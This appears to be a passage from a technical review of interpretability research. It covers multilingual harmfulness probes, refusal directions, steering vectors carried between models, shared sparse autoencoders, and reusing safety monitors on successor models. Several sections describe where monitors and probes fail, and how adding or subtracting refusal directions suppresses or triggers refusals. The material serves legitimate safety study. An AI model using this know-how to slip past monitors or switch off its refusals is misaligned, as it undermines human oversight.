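A probe for harmfulness can appear to work in every language if the harmless examples are too easy. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) fitted logistic-regression probes only on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. They grouped the languages by how much text is available in each: French, Spanish and Mandarin as high-resource, Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi as mid-resource, and Swahili, Telugu and Amharic as low-resource.

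Their easy data combined 200 harmful requests from AdvBench with 250 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a general collection. Their hard data came from XSTest, which sets its alarming but harmless questions against harmful prompts with similar wording. One passage of the paper describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe, apparently by mistake. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the languages in each group:

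| Languages | Qwen 2.5 7B, easy | Qwen 2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| High-resource | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Mid-resource | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Low-resource | 0.989 | 0.713 | 0.957 | 0.706 |

The English scores don't predict the drop. Amharic scores fell the most, from 0.977 to 0.561 in Qwen and from 0.912 to 0.547 in Aya, so the probes did little better than guessing on the hard Amharic prompts.

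The weakness didn't show up with the easy harmless prompts because they differ from the harmful ones in much more than harmfulness. A classifier using only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy English data and 0.534 on the hard data. The topics differ too. A model that detects that an Amharic prompt is about weapons, but not what the user wants to do with them, could still separate AdvBench from Alpaca. It would fail on XSTest, where topic doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

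Balani and Panda report that an earlier study by Aziz and colleagues found that harmfulness probes transferred well to low-resource languages, even though models refused far fewer harmful requests in them. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still represent harmfulness but fail to act on it. However, their harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones by topic, so we would also expect good transfer if the models recognised little more than the topic.

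However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harmless prompts, because the harmful prompts and the layer also changed between the two conditions. Balani and Panda chose whichever layer worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 for the easy data and layer 23 for the hard data. The best layer for English may work poorly for Amharic, so another layer might have transferred better. Using the same harmful prompts and the same layer throughout would show how much of the drop comes from the harmless prompts.

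The test prompts were also translations of the fitting prompts. With 450 prompts and thousands of activation entries, a probe can memorise individual prompts and then classify their translations correctly. This would help most in languages where the model represents a translation much like the original, which are probably the high-resource ones. Some of the difference between groups could therefore reflect how similarly the model represents translations in general, regardless of the concept being probed.

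Poor translation is another possible cause. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with the same version of NLLB-200 that Mathewson studied, translated them back, and scored how closely the result matched the English original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly identical scores, but in Qwen their AUROCs dropped by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019, so overall translation quality can't explain why the drops differ. However, the score covers the whole prompt, and a single mistranslated word can turn a safe XSTest prompt into an unsafe one while barely changing the score.

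The amount of available text also may not explain the drop. For each English word, Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu and about one in Mandarin. When Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and token count, resource level no longer significantly predicted the drop in either model. Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic in Qwen, yet it lost only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations.

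### Refusal directions across languages

A refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that affects whether it declines a request. It is usually calculated as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these directions in 14 languages and several model families in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Directions estimated in one language had similar effects in the others if the model already refused reliably in them. For example, adding the English direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages.

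Yoruba was the exception. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. Yoruba is the only one of the 14 languages with very little training text, so the study could not establish whether other low-resource languages behave the same way.

The agreement also depends partly on which prompts the researchers kept. Before estimating the direction for each language, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. The directions therefore come only from requests that already triggered some refusal, so they should be more alike than directions estimated from all harmful requests.

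Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added the English direction to Qwen 2.5 14B's activations for prompts in three more languages. The last column divides the fall in harmful compliance by the largest fall possible:

| Language | Before | After | Share of possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 53% |
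| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 53% |

In absolute terms, compliance with harmful requests fell twice as much in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian, but only because it was already so low in Belarusian. The model still complied with about two in five harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik.

The opposite problem, a ceiling effect, arises in experiments that weaken refusal. A language that starts at 0.92 can rise by only 0.08, so a final compliance of 0.92 may look like a strong effect when nothing has changed. Ivanova therefore divides the rise by the room available:

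Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

By this measure, a direction estimated from Tajik prompts had no effect in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from Tajik and Bashkir do not reliably affect refusal in any language. But when the formula is applied to the paper's compliance rates, the Tajik direction has 63% of its possible effect in Belarusian and 30% in English. The conclusion fits the Bashkir direction better, though that direction still had about a quarter of its possible effect in Belarusian.

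### Why geometry and behaviour came apart

The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English direction at the layer where Ivanova extracted the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Adding the English direction still halved harmful compliance in Bashkir.

These results are compatible because a model can respond to a direction in every language even if prompts in some languages don't produce it. Suppose a model's later layers trigger a refusal whenever the first entry of the activation exceeds 1, whatever the language. Harmless prompts in both languages have activation (0, 0), while harmful ones have (2, 0) in English and (0, 2) in Bashkir. The directions from harmless to harmful are perpendicular in the two languages, and the model complies with every harmful Bashkir request. Adding the English direction changes (0, 2) to (2, 2), and the model refuses.

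In this example, adding the direction also moves a harmless Bashkir prompt from (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the model refuses that too. A fall in compliance with harmful requests therefore doesn't show that the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in Bashkir. Researchers would need to report how often the model still answers harmless requests under the same intervention.

The choice of layer also matters, because a comparison at one layer can miss a similarity that appears at another. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction resembled it most at around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. All of these results come from a single model. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, so the check is least reliable for Bashkir.

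How well harmful and harmless prompts separate is also a poor guide to behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tighter and more distinct clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, but the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English direction remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If r is the English difference between harmful and harmless averages and s is the same difference in another language, the retained share is (r·s)/(r·r). For example, if r = (10, 0) and s = (1, 5), the share is 10%. The measured share was below 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about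 27%.

Native speakers also rewrote the harmful prompts to suit local culture, which addresses one weakness of translated data. The rewritten prompts gave nearly the same directions as literal translations, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. But both calculations subtract the same average over harmless prompts, so anything that distinguishes the harmful set as a whole, such as its topics, raises the similarity.

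A probe can succeed even when the retained share is small. If harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 along the English direction in English but by 1 in another language, a probe can still separate them perfectly in that language if each group varies by only 0.1. This may partly explain why Balani and Panda's probes reached 0.991 on easy Swahili prompts in Qwen, although Oppong and colleagues found a retained share of about −1% for Swahili in a Qwen model of similar size. The two studies also used different prompts, layers and ways of fitting a direction. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and warn that splitting words into many tokens may have distorted the activations, especially in Amharic.

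### Rotating other languages onto English

*Fair Fact-Checking* tests a shared arrangement more directly, by changing activations in one language to resemble English ones and checking whether the model's own judgements improve. Its method, RoSh, shifts and rotates an activation h:

h′ = (h − μ_L)R + μ_E

μ_L and μ_E are the average activations in the other language and in English, and R is the Procrustes rotation fitted on 750 translated claims. RoSh applies this transformation at up to three layers, at the position just before the model's answer, and the rest of the model runs as usual. A claim's score is how much more likely the model is to output TRUE than FALSE.

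The effect was largest where the model had done worst. Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.523 on Arabic claims, which is close to guessing, and RoSh raised it to 0.841. A linear probe fitted on the model's Arabic activations had already reached 0.871, so the activations contained information about truth that the model wasn't using. RoSh must have moved this information to where the later layers could use it, because a shift and rotation can be undone exactly and so can't add information.

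The study compared RoSh with eleven controls. Eight of them changed activations for claims in the seven other languages, with these average AUROCs over eight models:

| Change to the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| RoSh | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
| RoSh at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
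| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Random shift and rotation | 0.653 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The other three controls used English claims, on which the models scored 0.870 with no map applied. Mapping English onto itself left the score at 0.870, as expected. Mapping English towards the other languages lowered it to 0.842, and fitting a map on mismatched English claims lowered it to 0.660.

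The study counts a control as passed if it scores below RoSh. This is an easy standard for the random and mismatched rotations, which scored far below the untouched model and so mostly show that a bad rotation damages the computation. Rotation alone came closest to RoSh, with about three-quarters of its gain, while shifting alone achieved about two-fifths.

The unconstrained map failed, but Lee and Kondor found that unconstrained maps between models beat rotations even with 100 anchor pairs. They needed only a probe to read the mapped activation, whereas in RoSh the model's later layers have to compute from it, so distortions that wouldn't affect a probe may do more harm.

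A software fault can look like a failure to transfer. In the same study, DeepSeek 67B at first scored 0.501 on Chinese claims because a faulty tokenizer had deleted all the Chinese text. With a working tokenizer, it scored 0.855.

RoSh is good evidence that later layers can use other languages' activations once they are arranged as in English, but the controls don't establish that the rotation aligns truth specifically. Matched claims share names, topic and sentence pattern as well as truth value, and mismatching them removes all of these at once. The answer words also stayed in English for every language, so part of the gain could come from making the model more likely to answer in English. A more specific control would pair each claim with another that has the same sentence pattern and truth value but different names. If a rotation fitted to these pairs worked as well as RoSh, matching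 the names would be unnecessary. Pairing claims with the same pattern but opposite truth values would then test whether truth value affects the fit.

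## Testing whether a mapped representation has the same effect in another model

RoSh changed a model's answers, which a probe can't do. A probe can detect a concept that the model's later layers don't use, as in the earlier example of a copied model whose later layers had lost every connection to the truth direction. This may be one reason the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found classifies well but steers poorly.

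To test for the same effect, researchers run ordinary text through a source model and a target model and fit a map between their activations:

h_T ≈ A h_S + p

Here A is a matrix and p is a fixed vector. For activation patching, the vector they put into the target is A h_S + p, computed from a different input. For steering, the source vector is usually a difference of means, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻, so p cancels when both means pass through the map:

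(Aμ⁺ + p) − (Aμ⁻ + p) = Av

If the concept representation has a matched effect, adding Av to the target should do what adding v does to the source.

### The comparisons a causal test needs

The target's output can change for reasons that have nothing to do with a shared concept, and each of these comparisons addresses one of them:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The target model's own vector | How large an effect is possible at this layer? |
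| The source vector without the map | Does the map matter? |
| A random vector of equal length | Would any push of this size do the same? |
| A mapped vector for a different concept | Is the effect specific to the concept? |
| Fluency and performance on other tasks | What else did the vector change? |

The mapped vector's effect can be measured on a scale that runs from the effect of a random vector to that of the target model's own vector. Suppose the target refuses 10% of requests with a random vector, 70% with its own refusal vector and 55% with the mapped one. The mapped vector then recovers 45 of the 60 percentage points between the first two, or 75%.

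Comparing against unmapped activations is straightforward only if both models' activations have the same number of entries. Zhou and colleagues could make this comparison, and unrotated activations did worse than chance in their patching experiment.

A random vector is a weak control, because most of its length lies along directions in which the target model's activations barely vary. A fairer control is the difference between the source model's average activations on two arbitrary sets of texts, passed through the same map. This vector is made the same way as the mapped concept vector, but from texts that weren't chosen to differ in the concept.

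### Steering vectors carried from small models to large ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map relates the activations of any two models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They tested this on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, fitting the map on ten million tokens of general text, plus some chat data for the chat versions.

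In one experiment on refusal, researchers computed a steering vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, mapped it to a second model and used it to suppress refusals there. GPT-4.1 judged whether the responses were harmless. The mapped vector had about the same effect as the second model's own vector, but each point on the curve averages only 15 responses, so the experiment could miss a difference of 30 percentage points between their effects.

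A second experiment used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's attitudes, such as whether it would pursue its goals in secret. For each question, Bello and colleagues measured how strongly the 9-billion-parameter model preferred one answer to the other, first with its own steering vector and then with one mapped from the smaller model. The preferences under the two vectors had an average correlation between 0.73 and 0.98, depending on the question set.

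These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. At a steering strength of zero, both runs are the same unsteered model, so the correlation is exactly 1. Two vectors that hardly affected the model would also produce a correlation close to 1, because the model's existing preferences would dominate both runs. Correlating the changes that each vector causes would be more informative.

Another problem is that Bello and colleagues mapped each vector v to Av + p instead of Av, which adds the same p to every concept's vector. For example, if Av is (1, 0) for refusal and (0, 1) for dogs, and p is (3, 3), the mapped vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, although the vectors are perpendicular without p. Steering with a mapped vector for a different concept would have shown any effect of p, but the study compared mapped vectors only with the target model's own vectors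 and with no steering.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, left p out. They trained maps in both directions between the same two sizes of Gemma 2 and added a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. Their steering vectors were meant to make a model respond in a particular European language to 163 prompts that didn't ask for it. Without steering, it almost never did. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter model responded in the intended language:

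| Language | Own vector | Vector mapped from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

The German result is strong evidence of a matched effect because adding a random vector would almost never make a model write German. A random-vector control is therefore less necessary here.

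The French and Italian results show that a model's own vector doesn't set an upper limit on how well a mapped vector can work. The larger model has a direction that produces French at this layer, but the usual calculation, applied to its own activations, did not find it. Across the 20 languages tested, mapped vectors did much worse than the target's own vectors in some languages and much better in others. The averages hide these differences, because a drop from 32% success with the target's own vectors to 22% with the mapped ones looks like a modest, uniform loss.

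Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. The map was trained mostly on English web pages, which may have contained too little Greek to fit the relevant directions, just as Lee and Kondor's film reviews contained too little about jailbreaking. The failure for Greek could therefore mean either that the models represent Greek differently or that the map is inaccurate for Greek. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their weaker results on formatting instructions, since the map's training text lacked the special markers that structure a chat.

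The same study found that, in two GPT-2 models, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. One feature switched off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in both models, but in the larger model it also activated another head. Because a feature can gain a new effect while keeping its original one, a test should measure more than the intended behaviour.

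Both studies mapped representations only between models in the same family, so overlapping training data could explain much of their success. The choice of mapping method also matters. Bello and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear map.

### Sparse autoencoders and a dictionary for four models

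Researchers who don't want to choose a concept in advance often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each dᵢ is a direction and b is a constant. An encoder computes the strengths fᵢ, which are never negative and mostly zero. A sentence about a dog show in Paris might activate one feature for dogs, one for Paris and a few dozen others. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

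Bello and colleagues compared two such dictionaries to further support their hypothesis. They fitted a linear map from the 16,384 directions for the larger Gemma model to the 16,384 for the smaller one, and reported an error of about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But they matched directions by their position in the list, and nothing makes separately trained autoencoders list features in the same order.

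An error of 114 is close to what we would expect by chance. If every direction has length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's dictionary has a total norm of √16,384 = 128. The larger model's directions have 3,584 entries, so a map from them can explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the variance in an unrelated dictionary. That leaves an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. Random matrices would give a larger error if their entries were larger, so the comparison with them is little evidence that the dictionaries are related.

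*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary for four models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with between one and two billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but feature 8319 in one model must correspond to feature 8319 in the others. During training, all four models process the same text and must use the same 128 features to describe it. Each model's feature strengths must also reconstruct the other models' activations.

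The shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as four separate ones. The training rewards models for using the same features on the same text, so some of their agreement on when a feature is active comes from the training itself. The training doesn't reward features for having the same effect on the output, so the causal tests are more informative.

In one test, Ognev and colleagues added the direction for each of 280 features to every model's activations, at four times the feature's typical strong value. They listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most and compared the lists between models. The median overlap was 0.19, against 0.00 when they paired different features. Real agreement is probably higher because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, one geology feature promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and its Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

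They also steered with 12 labelled features, while other language models rated how often the concept appeared and how coherent the text was on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Strength | Increase in share of texts showing the concept | Coherence, three models | Without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.22 | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 3.8 to 4.3 |

Steering at strength 4 raised the rate by about 0.5, but the text became incoherent. The coherence figures exclude Gemma, whose text scored poorly even without steering. Steering with random features of equal size kept the rate within 0.04 of the unsteered rate at every strength, so the effect depends on the chosen direction.

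Features for broad topics, such as geology and religion, steered most or all of the models, but features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, steered none. A month feature can be active on the same words in all four models without making any of them write about months. If neither the mapped vector nor the target model's own vector steers the target, the mapped vector's lack of effect is therefore poor evidence against a shared representation.

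The features match more closely across models in what activates them than in what they do. For a sample of 100 features, Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature's description fitted the passages that activated it, and whether changing the feature had the described effect. The first score had a correlation of about 0.92 between models, and the second 0.37. They conclude that the features align only partly in function.

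Even that may be optimistic for the whole dictionary, because the 280 features in the token test were chosen partly for their high correlation between models. The experiments also steered each model with its own direction for a feature. They support the claim that corresponding features have related effects, but they don't test whether a vector from one model would work when mapped into another.

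### Good retrieval without a causal effect

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested whether activations mapped between model families match the right question and whether they have the same effect. He trained small neural networks to map middle-layer activations from one model to another. He then mapped the activations for 20 new questions and checked whether the nearest target activation belonged to the same question, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. To test the effect, he patched the mapped activation into the target model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and had the model generate 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's representation of the generated text was closest to its representation of the source question. As a control, he patched in the mapped activation for a different question.

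| Source and target | Retrieval | Causal success | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral 7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral 7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The positive result is 7 successes in 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for three comparisons. But the test treats the 30 trials as independent, when they are three attempts at each of ten questions. The seven successes could come from as few as three questions. Three questions in favour and none against would give a p-value of 0.25 even before the correction. The successful outputs were also only loosely related to the source question. For example, a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

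The two failures are just as hard to interpret, because the study didn't patch Mistral's own activation for each question into the same position. If that had also failed, the problem would be where or how the study patched activations, not the map. Cárdenas Piepereit mentions layer choice and reduced numerical precision as possible explanations. The experiment is a useful counterexample to the assumption that good retrieval guarantees an effect, but it is too small to show which pairs of architectures allow transfer.

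In the same study, the middle layers of Qwen2 and Google's FLAN-T5 had CKA scores of 0.013 to 0.015, while untrained copies with random weights scored 0.81 to 0.82. Neighbour overlap was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few very large activation entries in the trained models.

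Chance could produce both CKA values. The expected score for unrelated models is roughly their effective number of dimensions divided by one less than the number of inputs. The study's similarity data had 24 word pairs, or 48 inputs. If one large axis dominates both trained models, the chance score is about 1/47, or 0.02. If the untrained models spread their variance over 38 effective dimensions, the chance score is about 38/47, or 0.81. FLAN-T5 was not in the causal test, so these scores also aren't evidence about whether CKA predicts causal transfer.

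### The objection from model stitching

Model stitching freezes two networks and trains a layer to connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. Researchers often conclude that the two networks represent their inputs similarly if the combined network performs well, although the connecting layer may have learned to produce the right output without matching the representations.

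In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image classifiers at every pair of layers. Accuracy stayed high even between distant layers, as long as the sending layer came later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspected that the connecting layer was exploiting the receiving network, but their numerical check was inconclusive.

Suppose the receiving network gives true statements the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and answers "true" whenever the sum of the entries is positive. A connecting layer trained only to make the answers correct could send true statements to (0, 5) and false ones to (0, −5). Every answer would be right, but the receiving network would never produce these activations itself.

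Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, studied connecting layers in image classifiers. They compared ones trained on task loss, which rewards correct outputs, with ones trained to match the receiving network's activations. As a basic check, they joined layers within a single network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. Connecting layers trained to match activations passed every time, while those trained on task loss passed 64% of the time in one architecture and 24% in the other. A detector could often completely separate the activations produced by the connecting layers trained on task loss from natural ones, even when the combined network was accurate.

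This version of the objection is weaker against the cross-model steering studies, because Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained their maps to match activations on general text, without using the behaviour they later tested. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the receiving model could use the mapped activations. When they fed GPT-2 small's mapped activations into the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the error in predicting the next token was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's own 3.07. The match was worse between the two Gemma models, where the combined model's error was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model and 2.36 for the larger.

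A map fitted by matching activations can still link different concepts. Suppose the source model represents only whether a statement contains "reportedly", the target represents truth, and the word appears in every false statement used to fit the map. The best match then sends the source's word axis to the target's truth axis. The mapped activations look natural and the target responds to them as it should, even though the source doesn't represent truth.

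Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, demonstrated this with images. They trained one network on pictures with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, and another on ordinary pictures. In the deeper layers, the networks appeared highly similar under every kind of map tested, including maps trained to match activations.

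They solve this by training the map on images made by adjusting random noise until the first network's activation nearly equals its activation for a real photograph. If that network relies only on the coloured pixel, the adjusted image needs to reproduce little more than that pixel, and the second network responds to it as noise. A map trained on such images no longer works on normal ones. With this test, the measured similarity between the two networks quickly fell to chance as the connection moved to deeper layers.

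Both studies used only image classifiers. Researchers could adapt the test to language models by looking for statements that the source model represents identically but the target model doesn't. This would be harder because they can adjust pixels gradually but can only change text by whole tokens.

Stitching on task loss is still useful when it fails. Balogh and Jelasity point out that if even a map trained directly on the task can't make two networks work together, that is good evidence that they don't share what the task requires.

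### A shared concept or a shared trigger

A mapped vector can have the same effect in two models because it represents the same concept, or because it triggers the same output. A vector for falsehood may represent falsehood, or it may just make a model answer "no". These explanations agree on the most obvious test and differ on others:

| Test in the target model | If the vector represents falsehood | If it triggers "no" |
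|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the statement is true | "No" | "No" |
| Ask whether the statement is false | "Yes" | "No" |
| Ask for a corrected version | Changes the statement | Says "no" or is unaffected |

The first row has a likelihood ratio of 1, no matter how large the effect is or how well the random control was chosen. Most of the cross-model evidence falls in this row. The direction that Huang and colleagues mapped into Llama 2 could have represented harmfulness, or it could have switched off refusal. Bello and colleagues' refusal experiment is ambiguous in the same way, and the token lists in SharedSAE measure output directly. A trigger is also more likely near the end of a network, where fewer layers remain to compute anything from a concept. Chen and colleagues steered at about three-quarters of the models' depth, and Ognev and colleagues at about 85%.

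Patching can show whether an activation carries the concept or the output if the two disagree in the source model. In Jayabahu's game, a model about to lie to a rival has a true bit of 1 and an answer of 0. An experimenter could map its activation into a second model that is talking to an ally. The second model should answer 1 if the activation carries the truth and 0 if it carries the first model's answer. Repeating the experiment in the opposite direction would test whether the first model uses the representation too.

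Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, provides a method for such two-way tests. It learns a rotation for each model that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few entries, then swaps only those entries, both within and between models:

h′ = Q_T⁻¹[(I − D)Q_T h_T + D Q_S h_S]

Q_S and Q_T are the two rotations, up to a scale factor. D selects the entries to replace, and the rest of the target's activation stays the same. A successful swap should produce the output that the target would have given if only that one variable had been different. Requiring swaps to work in both directions addresses a weakness of one-way stitching, which can draw on information that the source model contains but doesn't use. The method still learns its rotations from behaviour, so it must be tested on new inputs and new tasks to rule out a trigger.

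Grant's work on counting suggests how to choose those tasks. One network is shown some objects and must respond once for each, while another must respond as many times as the remainder when the number of objects is divided by 4. Suppose an experimenter patches an activation from the first network, after it has been shown six objects, into the second. The second network should respond twice if the activation encodes the number six, but six times if it encodes an instruction to respond six times. Grant reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can encode numbers differently depending on the task, so even a count may not transfer between networks that use it for different purposes.

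## What universality would mean for reusing safety monitors and interventions

A developer who replaces a model would like to keep the safety tools that worked on the old one. Some are monitors, which raise an alarm when a probe's score passes a threshold. Others are steering interventions meant to make harmful output less likely. Both rely on a concept representation, but they depend on different things staying the same between the two models.

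### What has to carry over

A monitor reused in a new model has to keep ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its threshold also has to suit the new model's scores, and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) has to stay low enough for people to handle the alarms. AUROC measures only the ranking. Suppose harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3 in the old model and harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6, with the threshold at 3.5. If every score is 3 points higher in the new model, the AUROC is still 1, but the monitor flags every harmless prompt.

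A steering vector has a strength instead of a threshold. A strength that is too low for a model with large activations can ruin the output of a model with small ones. The vector also has to cause the intended change with few side effects.

| Tool | What must carry over | Claim it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor refitted for each model | Information about the concept | Decodability |
| Monitor reused unchanged | Ranking, threshold and false-positive rate | Fixed readout, plus similar scores in both settings |
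| Monitor reused through a rotation or distances to anchors | The same, and the relations among inputs | Matched relations, at least where the probe reads them |
| Reused steering vector | Strength, intended effect and few side effects | Matched effect |

A fixed readout makes reuse possible, but AUROC alone doesn't show that the threshold transfers. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found illustrates that a good monitor isn't necessarily a good steering vector.

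### Probes on successor models

Reuse should be easiest when developers train the new model from the old one, because the two then share axes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, it fitted a harmfulness probe on XSTest, whose harmless and harmful prompts use the same alarming words. It then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of the base model: the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

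The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and moving them to a successor changed the AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°.

Geometry explains why such a rotation lowers the AUROC so little. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size with centers d standard deviations apart, a perfectly aligned probe has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of that distance. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d of 1.81, and a 30° rotation leaves 87% of that, or 1.57, which lowers the AUROC only to 0.87. On the DeepSeek successors, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation,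 more than the 82% to 86% the formula predicts, possibly because part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't read.

Directions built from 38 labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", also mostly rotated by similar amounts in the DeepSeek successors, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. The angle between two models' directions therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a probe will transfer.

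These results support reusing a fixed probe within a line of related models, but they give little evidence about what the probe detects. A successor inherits its base model's artifacts along with its concepts, so a probe that detects alarming phrasing should also transfer. The base-model probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench.

The threshold was much less reliable than the ranking. At the default threshold, an estimated 50% chance of harm, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the DeepSeek successors, that last figure rose to 38% to 68%, even though the AUROC hardly changed. The scores had probably shifted upward relative to the threshold, as in the example above.

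A threshold can also be too high for new data. When the study set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, the base-model probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some of the misses may be debatable, but that could hardly explain such a large drop.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, about the same false-positive rate as the best of those probes had on alarming but harmless prompts. It raises 90 true alarms and about 300,000 false ones (0.30 × 999,900), so only about one alarm in 3,300 is real.

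Most traffic doesn't sound harmful, so the overall false-alarm rate would usually be lower. If 1% of the harmless prompts sound harmful, and the monitor flags 30% of those and 1% of the rest, it raises about 3,000 false alarms on prompts that sound harmful and 9,900 on ordinary ones. One alarm in 144 is then real. A benchmark made up only of prompts that sound harmful would miss the false alarms on ordinary prompts, which are the majority.

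For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000. Universality would not change this requirement, because it depends on how rare harmful prompts are in the traffic. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the second example, it would clear almost 99% of the prompts, and a slower, more thorough classifier would only need to check the rest.

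### Replacing coordinates with anchors

A probe for one model family can't read another family's activations directly. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map by describing each input through its angles to a fixed set of anchor inputs. If h(x) is the activation for input x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, its relative representation is

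r(x) = (angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k)))

where angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)). The list has k entries whatever the width of the model. Bakker and Louizos also join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so nobody has to decide which layers correspond.

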